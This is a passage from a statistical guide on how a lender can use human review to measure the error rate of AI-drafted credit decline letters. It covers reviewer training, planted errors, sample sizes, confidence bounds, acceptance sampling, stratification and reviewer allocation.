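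Step 1 partly avoids the problem that Farrow and colleagues found, because reviewers check the claims in each letter and nobody has to predict its errors. The same researchers tested a similar approach on 380 pairs of answers with tied scores, using a program that checked each claim against a web search. The program caught the planted error in about 78% of pairs. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the unaltered answers, and nobody verified how many of those flags were wrong. The lender's reviewers should raise fewer false alarms, because they can check a letter against a single decision record.

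### Choosing the reviewers

Only someone who can read a decision record and knows the lender's credit rules can judge whether a reason is true. Ordinary customers are better judges of whether an applicant would understand the letter. If the lender cares about both, it should ask the two groups separate questions.

Reviewing may not require a specialist for every type of loan. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when grading within their own specialty, but this was a weak test because they had to infer the specialties from the cases each physician received. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The rest came from the particular case or from chance.

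Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.4% where medical knowledge itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. These categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better information would not make reviewers unanimous. Still, giving reviewers a complete decision record is probably a better use of effort than searching for unusually consistent reviewers.

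Reviewers should also be independent of the people who built the system. In the clinical-note study, all the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose software they were testing, and the senior clinicians who settled disagreements belonged to its internal team. The paper reports that the best set-ups made fewer errors than human note-takers did in published figures. But when clinicians wrote notes for the study from the same kind of transcripts, those notes contained slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions, which is a more mixed result. This does not show that the counts are wrong. A lender testing its own system could have its compliance or audit staff settle the disputed letters.

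Blinding means hiding information that could sway a verdict. Schmidt and colleagues showed documents to 46 outside annotators in random order, without revealing which system had ranked them or what scores they had received. If the lender mixes model-drafted and staff-written letters, it should remove anything that reveals the source. It should also hide the verdicts of other reviewers and any automated judge, since people may defer to verdicts they have seen.

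The order in which reviewers read the letters can also distort results. If they read all the standard letters first and the complex ones late in the afternoon, the lender can't separate the effect of the complex letters' difficulty from that of the reviewers' tiredness. Giving each reviewer a different random order spreads the effect of tiredness across both strata. At ten minutes a letter, 200 letters take one person about 33 hours, so short sessions over a couple of weeks are more realistic than two long days. A flat fee per item also rewards reviewers for hurrying. Asgari and colleagues paid £5 a note, and each note meant checking about 29 sentences against a transcript of about 110.

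The lender can check for lapses by giving reviewers a few of the same letters again some weeks later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked twice at biopsies with atypical cells, a borderline finding, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. HealthBench contains no repeated gradings, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement among its physicians comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

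### Training rounds

Asgari and colleagues first taught their doctors one to one, then switched to a short online course and a questionnaire that doctors had to answer correctly to take part. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, gave its evaluators no specific instructions to look for hallucinations, and they agreed with each other less about safety than about other qualities. The study doesn't show that the missing instructions caused this, and it suggests that safety may be more subjective, but a lender still has good reason to tell its reviewers what to look for.

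In a training round, the lender's reviewers could each judge the same 20 letters alone and compare their verdicts. Some differences will come from carelessness, but others will expose gaps in the rubric, such as a missing rule on whether "limited credit experience" is an acceptable way to say "short credit history". The lender fixes the rubric's wording and repeats the exercise with 20 new letters. It then freezes the rubric and keeps all the training letters out of the final sample, because reviewers have already discussed them.

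### Planted errors

Trained reviewers still miss some errors. The lender can estimate how many by planting errors in some letters and counting how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 80% of the planted errors and find material errors in 2% of the real letters. If they miss real errors at the same rate as planted ones, the true share of letters with material errors is about 0.02 / 0.80 = 2.5%.

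This assumes that reviewers never fail a correct letter. If *s* is the share of bad letters they catch and *f* the share of good letters they wrongly fail, then

true rate = (observed rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With *f* at only 0.5%, the estimate falls from 2.5% to about 1.9%. When errors are rare, even a few false alarms make up a large share of the recorded failures. A senior reviewer can remove the false alarms by rechecking every failed letter. An observed rate of 2% in 200 letters means four letters to recheck, which takes less than an hour.

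The catch rate is itself an estimate. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 69% to 91%. An observed error rate of 2% then implies a true error rate between 2.2% and 2.9%, ignoring the sampling error in the 2%.

The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, reviewers will catch nearly all of them and the lender will underestimate how many real errors they miss. Farrow and colleagues changed only one thing in each answer, then used automated checks to confirm that the error was present and the text still read naturally. The lender could take correct letters and replace a true reason with a false one, delete a principal ground, or add a late payment that never happened. It should track each type separately, because a deleted ground leaves nothing odd in the text and may be much harder to spot. It should also plant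 errors in only a small share of the letters, since reviewers who find one in every fifth letter may become more alert than usual.

A subtle error that fools one reviewer may well fool a second. If two people each caught 80% of errors and their misses were independent, together they would miss only 4%. Shared misses would raise that figure, so the lender should test the pair working as they will in the real review. In the clinical-note study, the senior clinician stepped in only when two doctors disagreed, so an error both had missed would have stayed out of the count. The study reports no test with planted errors, so the true hallucination rate may be higher than 1.47%.

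## How many outputs to review

Many review policies set a fixed percentage, such as one letter in ten, but the same percentage supports different claims at different volumes. A small lender that sends 2,000 letters a year would read 200. If none contained a material error, it could claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.5% of its letters do. A lender that sends 40,000 would read 4,000, which would take about 670 hours at ten minutes a letter, and a clean result would support a claim of below 0.075%. If either lender only needs to show a rate below 1%, about 300 clean letters are enough.

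So before choosing how many outputs to review, the lender should decide which error rate it wants to rule out and how confident it wants to be, and estimate roughly how many errors reviewers will find.

### When reviewers find no errors

If a share *p* of all letters contain a material error, a randomly drawn letter is correct with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such letters are all correct with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, 100 letters would all be correct about 37% of the time, so 100 clean letters are weak evidence that the rate is lower. For 95% confidence, the lender needs a sample large enough that a system with error rate *p* would produce a clean result only 5% of the time:

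(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For *p* = 1% the answer is 298.1, so the lender needs 299 clean letters to support "below 1%" and 2,995 to support "below 0.1%". When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is very close to −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. Equivalently, if all *n* letters are clean, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

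The formula doesn't include the number of letters in the population. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* (2020), a handbook for bank examiners, uses the same calculation and states that sample size is independent of population size. The first three rows below come from its table, and the last is calculated with its formula for a stricter claim.

| Error rate to rule out | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
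|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 3% | 76 | 99 | 152 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The formula assumes a very large population, so it overestimates the sample needed for a small one. If there were only 500 letters in total, a sample of 225 clean letters would be enough to support "below 1%". With 40,000 letters, the difference is negligible.

These sample sizes are sufficient only if reviewers find no exceptions. In an OCC example, examiners sampled 29 loans to rule out a 10% exception rate, but found two exceptions. They could then say with 95% confidence only that the exception rate was no higher than 20.16%.

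The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch a share *s*, the lender should replace *p* with *s* × *p*. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that supporting "below 5%" takes about 119 reviewed AI agent records if the review misses half the violations. If it missed none, 59 would be enough. If its reviewers catch 80% of planted errors, and real errors are no harder to spot, the lender needs 373 clean letters instead of 299 to support "below 1%".

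### When reviewers find some errors

Suppose the lender set a limit of 3% in advance, and reviewers find six errors in 300 letters. The estimated error rate is 2%, which is below the limit, but this result doesn't rule out a true rate of 3%. If the true rate were 3%, about 20% of samples of this size would contain six errors or fewer.

The lender only needs to know how high the error rate might be, so it can calculate a one-sided upper bound instead of a two-sided interval. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound is the true error rate at which just 5% of samples would contain six or fewer errors, which is about 3.9%. The system fails because this bound is above the 3% limit. The true rate could still be below 3%, and may well be 2%, but 300 letters were too few to demonstrate that.

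The usual normal approximation gives a lower bound. It takes the observed rate *p̂* and adds a multiple of the standard error:

*p̂* + 1.645 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*) / *n*) ≈ 3.3%.

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of 1.96 because the whole 5% risk is now on one side. This formula can understate the upper bound because it calculates the standard error from the observed error rate. If a sample happens to contain too few errors, both the estimated rate and the standard error are too low. If it contains no errors, the standard error is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of 0%, even though the sample doesn't prove that all the lender's letters are error-free.

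Wilson's method also uses a normal approximation, but it calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed one. It keeps every rate *p* that is close enough to the observed rate, given the standard error *p* itself would produce. Solving for the highest such rate, with *z* = 1.645, gives

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* + *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*) ≈ 3.8%.

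All three methods fail the system at six errors, but they disagree about samples with slightly fewer.

| Errors in 300 letters | Estimate | Normal upper bound | Wilson upper bound | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| 3 | 1.00% | 1.94% | 2.48% | 2.56% |
| 4 | 1.33% | 2.42% | 2.94% | 3.02% |
| 5 | 1.67% | 2.88% | 3.38% | 3.47% |
| 6 | 2.00% | 3.33% | 3.82% | 3.91% |

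With a 3% limit on the error rate, the exact method allows three errors, Wilson's allows four and the normal approximation allows five. A system whose true error rate is exactly 3% should pass no more than 5% of the time. It would pass about 2% of the time under the exact method, 5.2% under Wilson's and 11% under the normal approximation.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in simulations. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated thousands of small tests with known success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 test questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time. That figure averages over true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the approximation does worse near zero, where a lender's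 error rate lies.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's method, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all error rates as equally likely. They consider the exact method too cautious, and the 2% figure above supports this. Excess caution is easier to defend when the output is a legally required notice, and the drawback is modest. Either choice is reasonable if the lender makes it before the review. If the lender found four errors in 300 letters and then chose the method, that choice could decide the result.

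The lender also has to consider how likely a good system is to fail. If it reads 300 letters and uses the exact method, a system with a true error rate of 1% has about a 65% chance of passing the 3% limit. At a true rate of 2%, the chance is only 15%. Reading 350 letters and allowing five errors raises the 1% system's chance to about 86%. A system with a true rate of 3% would then pass about 4.8% of the time instead of 2%, which is still within the 5% the lender accepts. Because the 2% system is much closer to the limit, the lender would have to read roughly 1,600 letters to give it an 80% chance of passing. If earlier results suggest a rate near 2%, improving the prompt may be a better use of time than reading another 1,300 letters.

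### Acceptance sampling

Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before language models, and one method they used is acceptance sampling, which means inspecting part of a batch to decide whether to accept all of it. According to *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US standards institute NIST, the statisticians Dodge and Romig popularised the method, and the US military used it in the Second World War to test bullets, which could not all be test-fired and still be shipped.

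A lot is the batch on which the inspector makes a single decision. For the lender, a month's letters, about 3,300, would be a natural lot. The inspector draws *n* items at random and accepts the lot if at most *c* of them are defective, where *c* is the acceptance number. Suppose the lender reviews 125 letters and accepts the month's letters if it finds no more than three errors. The probability of acceptance at a true error rate *p* is the sum of the probabilities of finding zero, one, two or three errors:

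P(accept) = Σ C(125, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)¹²⁵⁻ᵏ, for *k* = 0 to 3.

C(125, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 125 letters contain errors. Plotting this probability against *p* gives the plan's operating characteristic curve. The table below lists points on that curve and compares them with those for the stricter rule of at most three errors in 300 letters.

| True error rate | Accepted: 125 letters, at most 3 errors | Accepted: 300 letters, at most 3 errors |
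|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99.6% | 93% |
| 1% | 96% | 65% |
| 2% | 76% | 15% |
| 3% | 48% | 2% |
| 4% | 26% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 12% | under 0.1% |

NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* defines two risks that can be read from the curve. The producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot of acceptable quality. If the lender considers a 1% error rate acceptable, this risk is about 4% under the 125-letter plan. The consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with an intolerable error rate. If the lender considers 5% intolerable, this risk is 12.4%, or 13.0% with the Poisson approximation, a common shortcut for rare events. Here the applicants who receive false reasons bear the consumer's risk.

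Passing a plan designed around a 1% error rate doesn't show that a lot's error rate is 1% or less, because a lot with a 3% error rate passes the 125-letter plan almost half the time. If reviewers find three errors in 125 letters, the lot passes even though the exact upper bound on its error rate is about 6.1%. NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding what to do with a lot, not for estimating its quality. A lender that wants to tell an examiner that the error rate is below 3% needs the stricter rule.

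US bank examiners already use acceptance sampling on lending records. The FFIEC (2017), a council of US financial regulators, has a two-stage plan for checking mortgage data against loan files. For a lender with between 501 and 100,000 records, examiners select 79 and check 35 first. They stop if no data field has more than one error. Otherwise they check the other 44, and they direct the lender to correct and resubmit any field with four or more errors in total. The sample is the same size for 600 records as for 90,000. Above 100,000 records, the sample rises to 159, but the resubmission threshold tightens from about 5% of the sample to 2.5%.

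The FFIEC plan is fairly lenient. By the binomial formula, a field with a true error rate of 5% stays below the resubmission threshold about 58% of the time. Examiners can still order a correction below the threshold if the errors make the data unreliable. The plan would be a poor template for letters that each carry a legal duty, but it is a useful precedent for setting the sample size, the definition of an error and the consequence of failure in advance.

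### Applying these methods to letters

The formulas work as well for letters as for bullets because the lender draws the letters at random, one by one, from a complete list. The letters can vary in difficulty, and the errors can be concentrated in certain parts of the year. If the lender drew whole days or branches at a time, it would need a different calculation.

A mixed lot can still pass when one type of letter has a high error rate. Suppose 0.5% of the standard letters and 3% of the complex ones contain errors, for an overall rate of 1%. The 125-letter plan would accept the lot about 96% of the time, although the complex letters are six times as likely to be wrong. The estimate of the overall rate remains valid, so tianpan.co's *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that applies these methods to AI systems, overstates the problem when it argues that mixing workflows destroys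 the statistics.

By the same post's figures, reviewing a flat percentage over-inspects large batches, contrary to the post's claim that it under-inspects them. A lot of 3,200 needs a sample of 125, but a 10% rule would require 320.

A bigger difference is that the inspector samples bullets from a lot that already exists, whereas the lender usually wants to know about letters the system hasn't written yet. No sample of past letters, however large, can show that the model, the prompt and the mix of applicants will stay the same.

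A manufacturer can inspect every item in a rejected lot and replace the defective ones, but the lender would need about 550 hours to read a month's 3,300 letters, and the 30-day deadline for notifying applicants would still apply. The lender could instead fix the prompt and regenerate all the letters, but these could contain new errors, so they would form a new lot and need a new sample. Reviewers also have to read the stored text that the applicant received or will receive, because running the model again may produce a different letter.

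Manufacturers and their customers can also agree on an acceptable share of defects, but Regulation B has no permitted error rate. The OCC's handbook offers a sensible way to set a limit in such cases. Examiners should treat the tolerance rate as the error rate they want to confirm is not exceeded, not necessarily as an acceptable rate.

### Passing a system that should fail

A lender can undermine a sound plan by stopping when the results look good. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 3%, and the lender recalculates the exact upper bound after every letter and stops as soon as the bound falls below 3%. The lender would stop after 99 letters with no errors, 157 with one, 208 with two or 257 with three. The chance of a false pass within 300 letters is about 11%, compared with 2% if the lender had committed to reading all 300. That chance rises the longer the lender is willing to keep reading.

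The lender can look at early results if the plan allows it. NIST describes double and sequential plans, which set rules in advance for when to accept, reject or take more items. The FFIEC's plan is a double plan. The lender can also safely stop early once a system has failed. If the rule allows three errors in 300 letters and reviewers find a fourth at letter 150, the remaining letters can't change the verdict. But the lender shouldn't report 4 in 150 as the error rate, because it stopped when an error appeared. The OCC tells examiners who stop early not to use the results to estimate a rate.

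The second danger is reusing a sample. After finding six errors in 300 letters, the lender may rewrite the prompt until the same 300 applications produce no errors. The rule of three would then seem to support "below 1%". But the lender has changed the prompt to suit those applications, and the next 300 letters may contain errors the lender has not seen. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. It used fixed rules to classify the models' replies and corrected the rules until the classifications agreed with a separate reading. Because the rules were refined on those same replies, the paper states that the agreement is not held-out validation, meaning a test on material that played no part in development.

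Drawing a fresh sample for each new prompt solves only part of the problem. If the lender tests five prompts, each with a true error rate of 5%, on separate samples of 125 letters, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%. The lender should therefore use separate letters for development and draw the validation sample only after freezing the prompt. If the system fails, the lender should record the failure so that anyone who reads about a later pass knows how many attempts came before it.

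Lenders should also set the limit before seeing the data. A lender that finds six errors in 300 letters, calculates an upper bound of 3.9% and then sets the limit at 4% has chosen a limit it already knew it would meet. The OCC forbids examiners to change the tolerance rate or the confidence level once they have selected the items. Before selecting the letters, the lender should write down the tolerance rate, the confidence level, the sample size, the definition of a material error and the method for calculating the bound.

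It should also be able to prove when it did so. In *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026), a study of whether language models notice defects in grading schemes, the researchers did this when they added three models. They registered the amendment with a time stamp and a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and kept the same decision rules for the new models.

### Errors too rare for review

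Human review can't show that errors are rarer than one in 100,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 300,000 letters without a single error, which is seven and a half years of the lender's output and some 50,000 hours of reading. At a true rate of one in 100,000, a year's 40,000 letters would contain no such error about 67% of the time. Reviewers who read all of them and missed nothing would know how many errors that year's letters contained, but they could tell little about whether the system's long-run rate is one in 100,000 or one in 50,000.

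No sample can prove that the error rate is zero. The OCC tells examiners that they can't rule out a non-zero exception rate unless they test the whole population. For very rare but serious errors, the lender has to rely on preventive controls and red-teaming.

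## Which outputs to review

The result applies only to the letters in the sampling frame, no matter how many letters reviewers read, so the lender should choose the frame carefully.

### Choosing the sampling frame

If the system is already in use, the lender can sample from its log of sent letters, but it should first compare the number of letters in the log with the number of declines in the scoring system. Suppose there were 40,000 declines but only 39,200 logged letters, 2% of which contain errors. The 800 missing letters could all be correct or all be wrong, so the error rate for the full 40,000 could be anywhere from 1.96% to 3.96%, even before allowing for sampling error. The missing letters may also be unusually bad, for instance if staff rewrote them because the drafts were poor. Duplicates matter too, because a letter logged twice has twice the chance of selection.

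Before release, the lender has no sent letters to review, but it can run the system on last year's decision records, much as OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model. This keeps the real mix of cases, including odd ones that nobody would think to invent. It leaves out anything that has changed since, such as a new loan product or credit rule. Past chatbot conversations have another limitation, because users were replying to what the old system wrote.

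A pilot tests the whole process, including the retrieval step and any staff approval, on current applicants. A one-month pilot would produce about 3,300 letters, about 660 of them complex. It wouldn't cover other months or branches that didn't take part, and staff may check drafts more carefully during the pilot than they will a year later.

The lender's staff can also write test cases, which is useful for situations that are rare or haven't happened yet. But they will include only the problems they think of, and nobody knows how common each case would be in real use. Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to draft NIST guidance, points to a growing number of field reports that AI agents perform differently in deployment than on benchmarks. The lender should therefore report the error rate on written cases separately.

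Last year's decision records are probably the best frame before release, and the log of sent letters is best afterwards. NIST warns that people generalize some AI evaluation results without justification. To avoid this, the lender should write down what its frame leaves out and limit its claim to what the frame covers. It should also choose the letters with a random number generator and keep the seed (the generator's starting value) so that an auditor can redraw the same sample.

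### Several letters from one case

Suppose the lender draws 100 past cases and generates three letters for each. Reviewers then have 300 letters to read, but the three letters for each case are not independent evidence, because a confusing decision record may lead to the same false reason in all three.

The within-case correlation, ρ, measures how alike the verdicts on letters from the same case are. At ρ = 0, they are no more alike than verdicts on letters from different cases. At ρ = 1, all three letters always pass or fail together, and the second and third add nothing. With *m* letters per case, the sampling variance of the estimated error rate is larger than for independent letters by a factor known as the design effect:

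1 + (*m* − 1)ρ = 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, for three letters per case and ρ = 0.5.

The 300 letters therefore carry as much information as 150 letters from different applicants. At an error rate of 2%, the standard error is about 1.14 percentage points, compared with 0.81 for 300 independent letters. If reviewers find no errors in the 300 letters, a realistic upper limit on the error rate is about 2%, rather than the 1% that the rule of three gives for 300 independent letters.

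Generating more letters from the same cases soon adds little information. With ρ = 0.5, ten letters for each of the 100 cases would give reviewers 1,000 letters to read, but only as much information as about 182 independent letters. No number of letters from those 100 cases could provide more information than 200 independent letters. If reviewers have time for 300 letters, the lender should draw 300 applicants and generate one letter for each.

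Different cases can also be too similar to count as independent. *EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of office tasks, gives a common group label to tasks that share sources or templates, or have near-duplicate workflows, to check for overlap. The lender could likewise give a common label to cases that share an underwriter's standard wording.

### A fixed set of cases and the wider population

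The calculation above treats the 100 cases as a sample from a larger population. If the lender just wanted to know how the system performs on those 100 cases, the only uncertainty would come from variation between letters for the same case, and the standard error would be about 0.57 points. Treating the 300 letters as independent gives a standard error of 0.81 points, which is too large for those 100 cases and too small for the wider population.

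*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) makes this distinction for AI benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance on all similar questions that could have been in it. Two systems can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. The lender needs an estimate of generalized accuracy, because future applicants won't have the same records as past ones.

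The simplest way to get it from repeated letters is to average the verdicts for each case and then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates how much the questions differ in difficulty. In a simple version for the lender, case *i* produces a bad letter with probability *p*ᵢ, where

log(*p*ᵢ / (1 − *p*ᵢ)) = μ + *b*ᵢ.

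Here μ describes a typical case, and *b*ᵢ is how far case *i* departs from it. The model assumes these departures follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it estimates μ and σ from all the letters together. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes such a term for each prompt because the study ran each prompt repeatedly under different settings. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, the term can represent the day of the test in defence testing, which helps testers draw conclusions beyond the few days they observed.

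When reporting results from such a model, the lender has to distinguish the error rate for a typical case from the average over all cases, which is the rate applicants as a group face. If a typical case has a 1% error rate and σ is 2, the average is about 4.4%, because a minority of hard cases fail very often.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on 22 frontier language models and three public benchmarks. When the mixed model suited the data, it gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simple averages, often with narrower confidence intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions, some of which can be checked using the model. A lender may gain less, because it has only one system and would have to pay people to read every extra letter generated for the same case. With just one letter per case, it couldn't estimate σ, because it couldn't tell whether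 a bad letter came from a hard case or from random variation between drafts.

Generating several letters for the same case is more useful for finding the cause of errors. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two tasks in one of the benchmarks, but NIST reports that their answers to any one question were more consistent on the task about tables than on the task about logical fallacies. More of the variation on the table task was between questions. If the letters for a case are wrong every time, that suggests a problem with the record or the prompt, but if one in three is wrong, the lender may need to check each letter before sending it.

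### Sampling the complex letters more heavily

The lender has assumed that complex cases produce more errors. It should check this, because people can misjudge difficulty. In NIST's summary, question writers' difficulty labels for one set of science questions were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

Suppose the true error rates are 1% for standard letters and 6% for complex ones. The overall rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. A simple random sample of 300 would include about 60 complex letters, but chance could make it 50 or 70. With proportional stratification, the lender draws exactly 240 standard and 60 complex letters. The standard error of the overall rate is then

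√(*W*₁²*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂²*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂),

where *W* is a stratum's share of all letters, *p* its error rate and *n* the number of letters reviewed from it.

For a fixed number of reviews, this is smallest when each *n* is proportional to *W*√(*p*(1 − *p*)). That product is about 0.080 for the standard stratum and 0.047 for the complex one, so the optimal split of 300 letters is about 188 and 112. The complex stratum gets more than its proportional share because its verdicts vary more.

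| Standard and complex letters reviewed | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, complex stratum |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample, about 240 and 60 | 0.81 points | about 3.1 points |
| Proportional strata, 240 and 60 | 0.80 points | 3.1 points |
| Optimal split, 188 and 112 | 0.73 points | 2.2 points |
| Equal split, 150 and 150 | 0.76 points | 1.9 points |

Proportional stratification barely improves the overall estimate. The optimal split does somewhat better, and a simple random sample would need about 364 letters to match its precision. But the larger gain is a better estimate of the error rate among complex letters. The exact 95% upper bound on that rate is 14.6% if reviewers find four errors in 60 complex letters, and 11.4% if they find seven in 112. An equal split gives up a little overall precision to estimate that rate better, which may suit a lender deciding whether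 staff should write the complex letters instead.

The optimal split depends on error rates the lender doesn't know yet. If both strata actually had a 2% error rate, the 188/112 split would give an overall standard error of 0.86 percentage points, slightly worse than a simple random sample. A small pilot would help the lender avoid an extreme split based on a bad guess.

Any unequal split requires reweighting. Suppose reviewers find two errors in the 188 standard letters and seven in the 112 complex ones. Nine errors in 300 letters is 3%, but complex letters make up 37% of the sample and only 20% of the year's letters. The correct estimate weights each stratum by its real share:

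0.8 × 2/188 + 0.2 × 7/112 ≈ 2.1%.

Each standard letter in the sample represents about 170 letters, and each complex one about 71. The weighted estimate is about 840 bad letters a year; without weighting, it would be 1,200.

An acceptance rule such as "at most three errors in 300 letters" would also need to change. At the assumed error rates, a sample with the optimal split would contain 8.6 errors on average, compared with six in a simple random sample, so the same system would fail more often. The lender could set a separate limit for each stratum, or calculate an upper bound for the weighted error rate with a method designed for stratified samples.

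The lender can also define strata by other features it knows before anyone reads the letters, including scores from an automated judge. It might separate out applicants who receive letters in Spanish, for example. If there were 800 such letters a year, a simple random sample of 300 from all letters would include about six. To support a claim of "below 1%" for that group alone, the lender would need about 250 clean letters, nearly as many as for the whole population. That effort is justified only for groups whose results the lender would act on.

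The lender might also group letters by how much harm an error could do, which the formula for the optimal split does not include. A false statement about bankruptcy could do more harm than one about job history, so letters that mention bankruptcy may deserve extra reviews even if errors in them are no more common.

Strata can combine several features. To check its tasks, EVOCOWORK sampled 24 from each of four kinds of office work, spread over difficulty levels and sources. Each kind had 60 tasks, so the equal samples were also proportional, and the results could be combined without reweighting. The lender's two strata differ in size, so the lender would have to reweight results from equal samples before combining them.

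### One reviewer or two

With time for 300 reviews, the lender can have one reviewer judge each of 300 letters or two reviewers judge each of 150. A simple model shows why more letters usually give a more precise average. If *n* letters each get *k* reviews, the variance of the average is

σ²(letters)/*n* + σ²(reviews)/(*nk*).

The first term comes from real differences between letters, and the second from random differences between reviews of the same letter. The total number of reviews, *nk*, is fixed, so the second term stays the same however the lender divides them. The first term shrinks as *n* grows, which favours one review per letter.

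Experiments with translations support this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in translations of 181 documents for each of two language pairs. Simulated studies with one rater per document ranked the translation systems more consistently than studies with two raters per document and half as many documents. This result concerns the ranking of systems by expert raters, and the paper doesn't test how well each design measures the absolute quality of one system. Rankings were also much more stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a document, so a lender comparing two prompts should have the same reviewer read both letters for an applicant.

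In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about more subjective judgements, such as whether a comment is toxic. They simulated one model that answered like the human raters and another that was slightly worse, then looked for the way to tell them apart with the fewest ratings. When they scored the models against the raters' most common label, one or two raters per item worked best for four of five datasets. In one simulation, the better model scored higher 86% of the time with one rating on each of 2,500 items, but only 41% of the time with 100 ratings on each of 25 items. When they scored the models against the full range of the raters' answers, the best number of raters was between 40 and 240.

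In *Building better AI benchmarks* (2026), a blog post about the study, Korn and Welty conclude that reliable results often need more than ten raters per item. This applies mainly when the range of opinion is part of what the test measures. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) similarly found that the best balance between items and ratings per item depended on the metric. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a theoretical result by Dorner and Hardt that favours new items over repeated labels when the budget is large enough, under particular assumptions about comparing two systems. In a crowdsourcing study, *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) found that one or two raters per input worked best for most budgets, depending on how it combined the ratings.

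The 2025 simulations favoured one or two raters per item. However, they treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. In a follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings instead. On a set of toxic comments, detecting the worse model by its accuracy took 500 ratings when batches rated by the same people were split up, and 2,500 when they were kept together. One rater per comment was still best there, but on two other datasets the best number for accuracy was 40 or 100. The preference for one or two raters is therefore not settled for subjective judgements. The lender's reviewers have a decision record to check, so they may disagree less than the raters in these datasets. But the lender should still divide the letters among several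 reviewers, because one unusually lenient person could otherwise distort the result.

The simple variance model also ignores errors that reviewers miss. Suppose the true error rate is 2% and each reviewer catches 80% of errors. A single reviewer would record an average rate of 1.6%. Two reviewers would record 1.92% if they missed errors independently and the lender counted every error that either found. With 300 reviews, sampling error matters more than this difference, so one reviewer per letter still gives a more accurate estimate. Above roughly 1,400 reviews, using two reviewers on half as many letters would be more accurate. That threshold would be higher if reviewers tended to miss the same errors.

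A sensible compromise is to draw 250 letters, give each to one reviewer, and have a second reviewer judge a random 50 of them. That takes 300 reviews and shows how much reviewers agree. A pilot like this can also guide later reviews. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much variation comes from items and from raters, then calculating how many of each a study needs.

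More reviewers per item make sense when their verdicts will be the standard for judging something else. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had five experts label a stratified sample of 135 items for each automated judge they checked, and used the majority label as the standard (*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*).

The lender could also save time by checking only part of each letter. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) used a similar approach in a public evaluation of systems that answer questions with citations. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but judges checked only the first so that the budget would cover more topics. The results therefore can't show whether later citations were worse. If the lender checked only the first reason in each letter, it likewise couldn't tell whether later reasons were worse.

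### Hand-picked letters and the discarded pile

Reviewers will find more defects per hour if they read letters that applicants complained about, or drafts that staff thought doubtful. But like red-teaming, this can't produce an error rate for all letters. If 60 applicants complain and 30 of their letters contain a material error, the lender knows only that at least 30 letters were wrong. Dividing 30 by 40,000 would probably understate the error rate, because an applicant who receives a false but plausible reason may never know to complain. Reviewing only drafts that show signs of model uncertainty can also miss errors, because a model can produce a false reason without any such sign.

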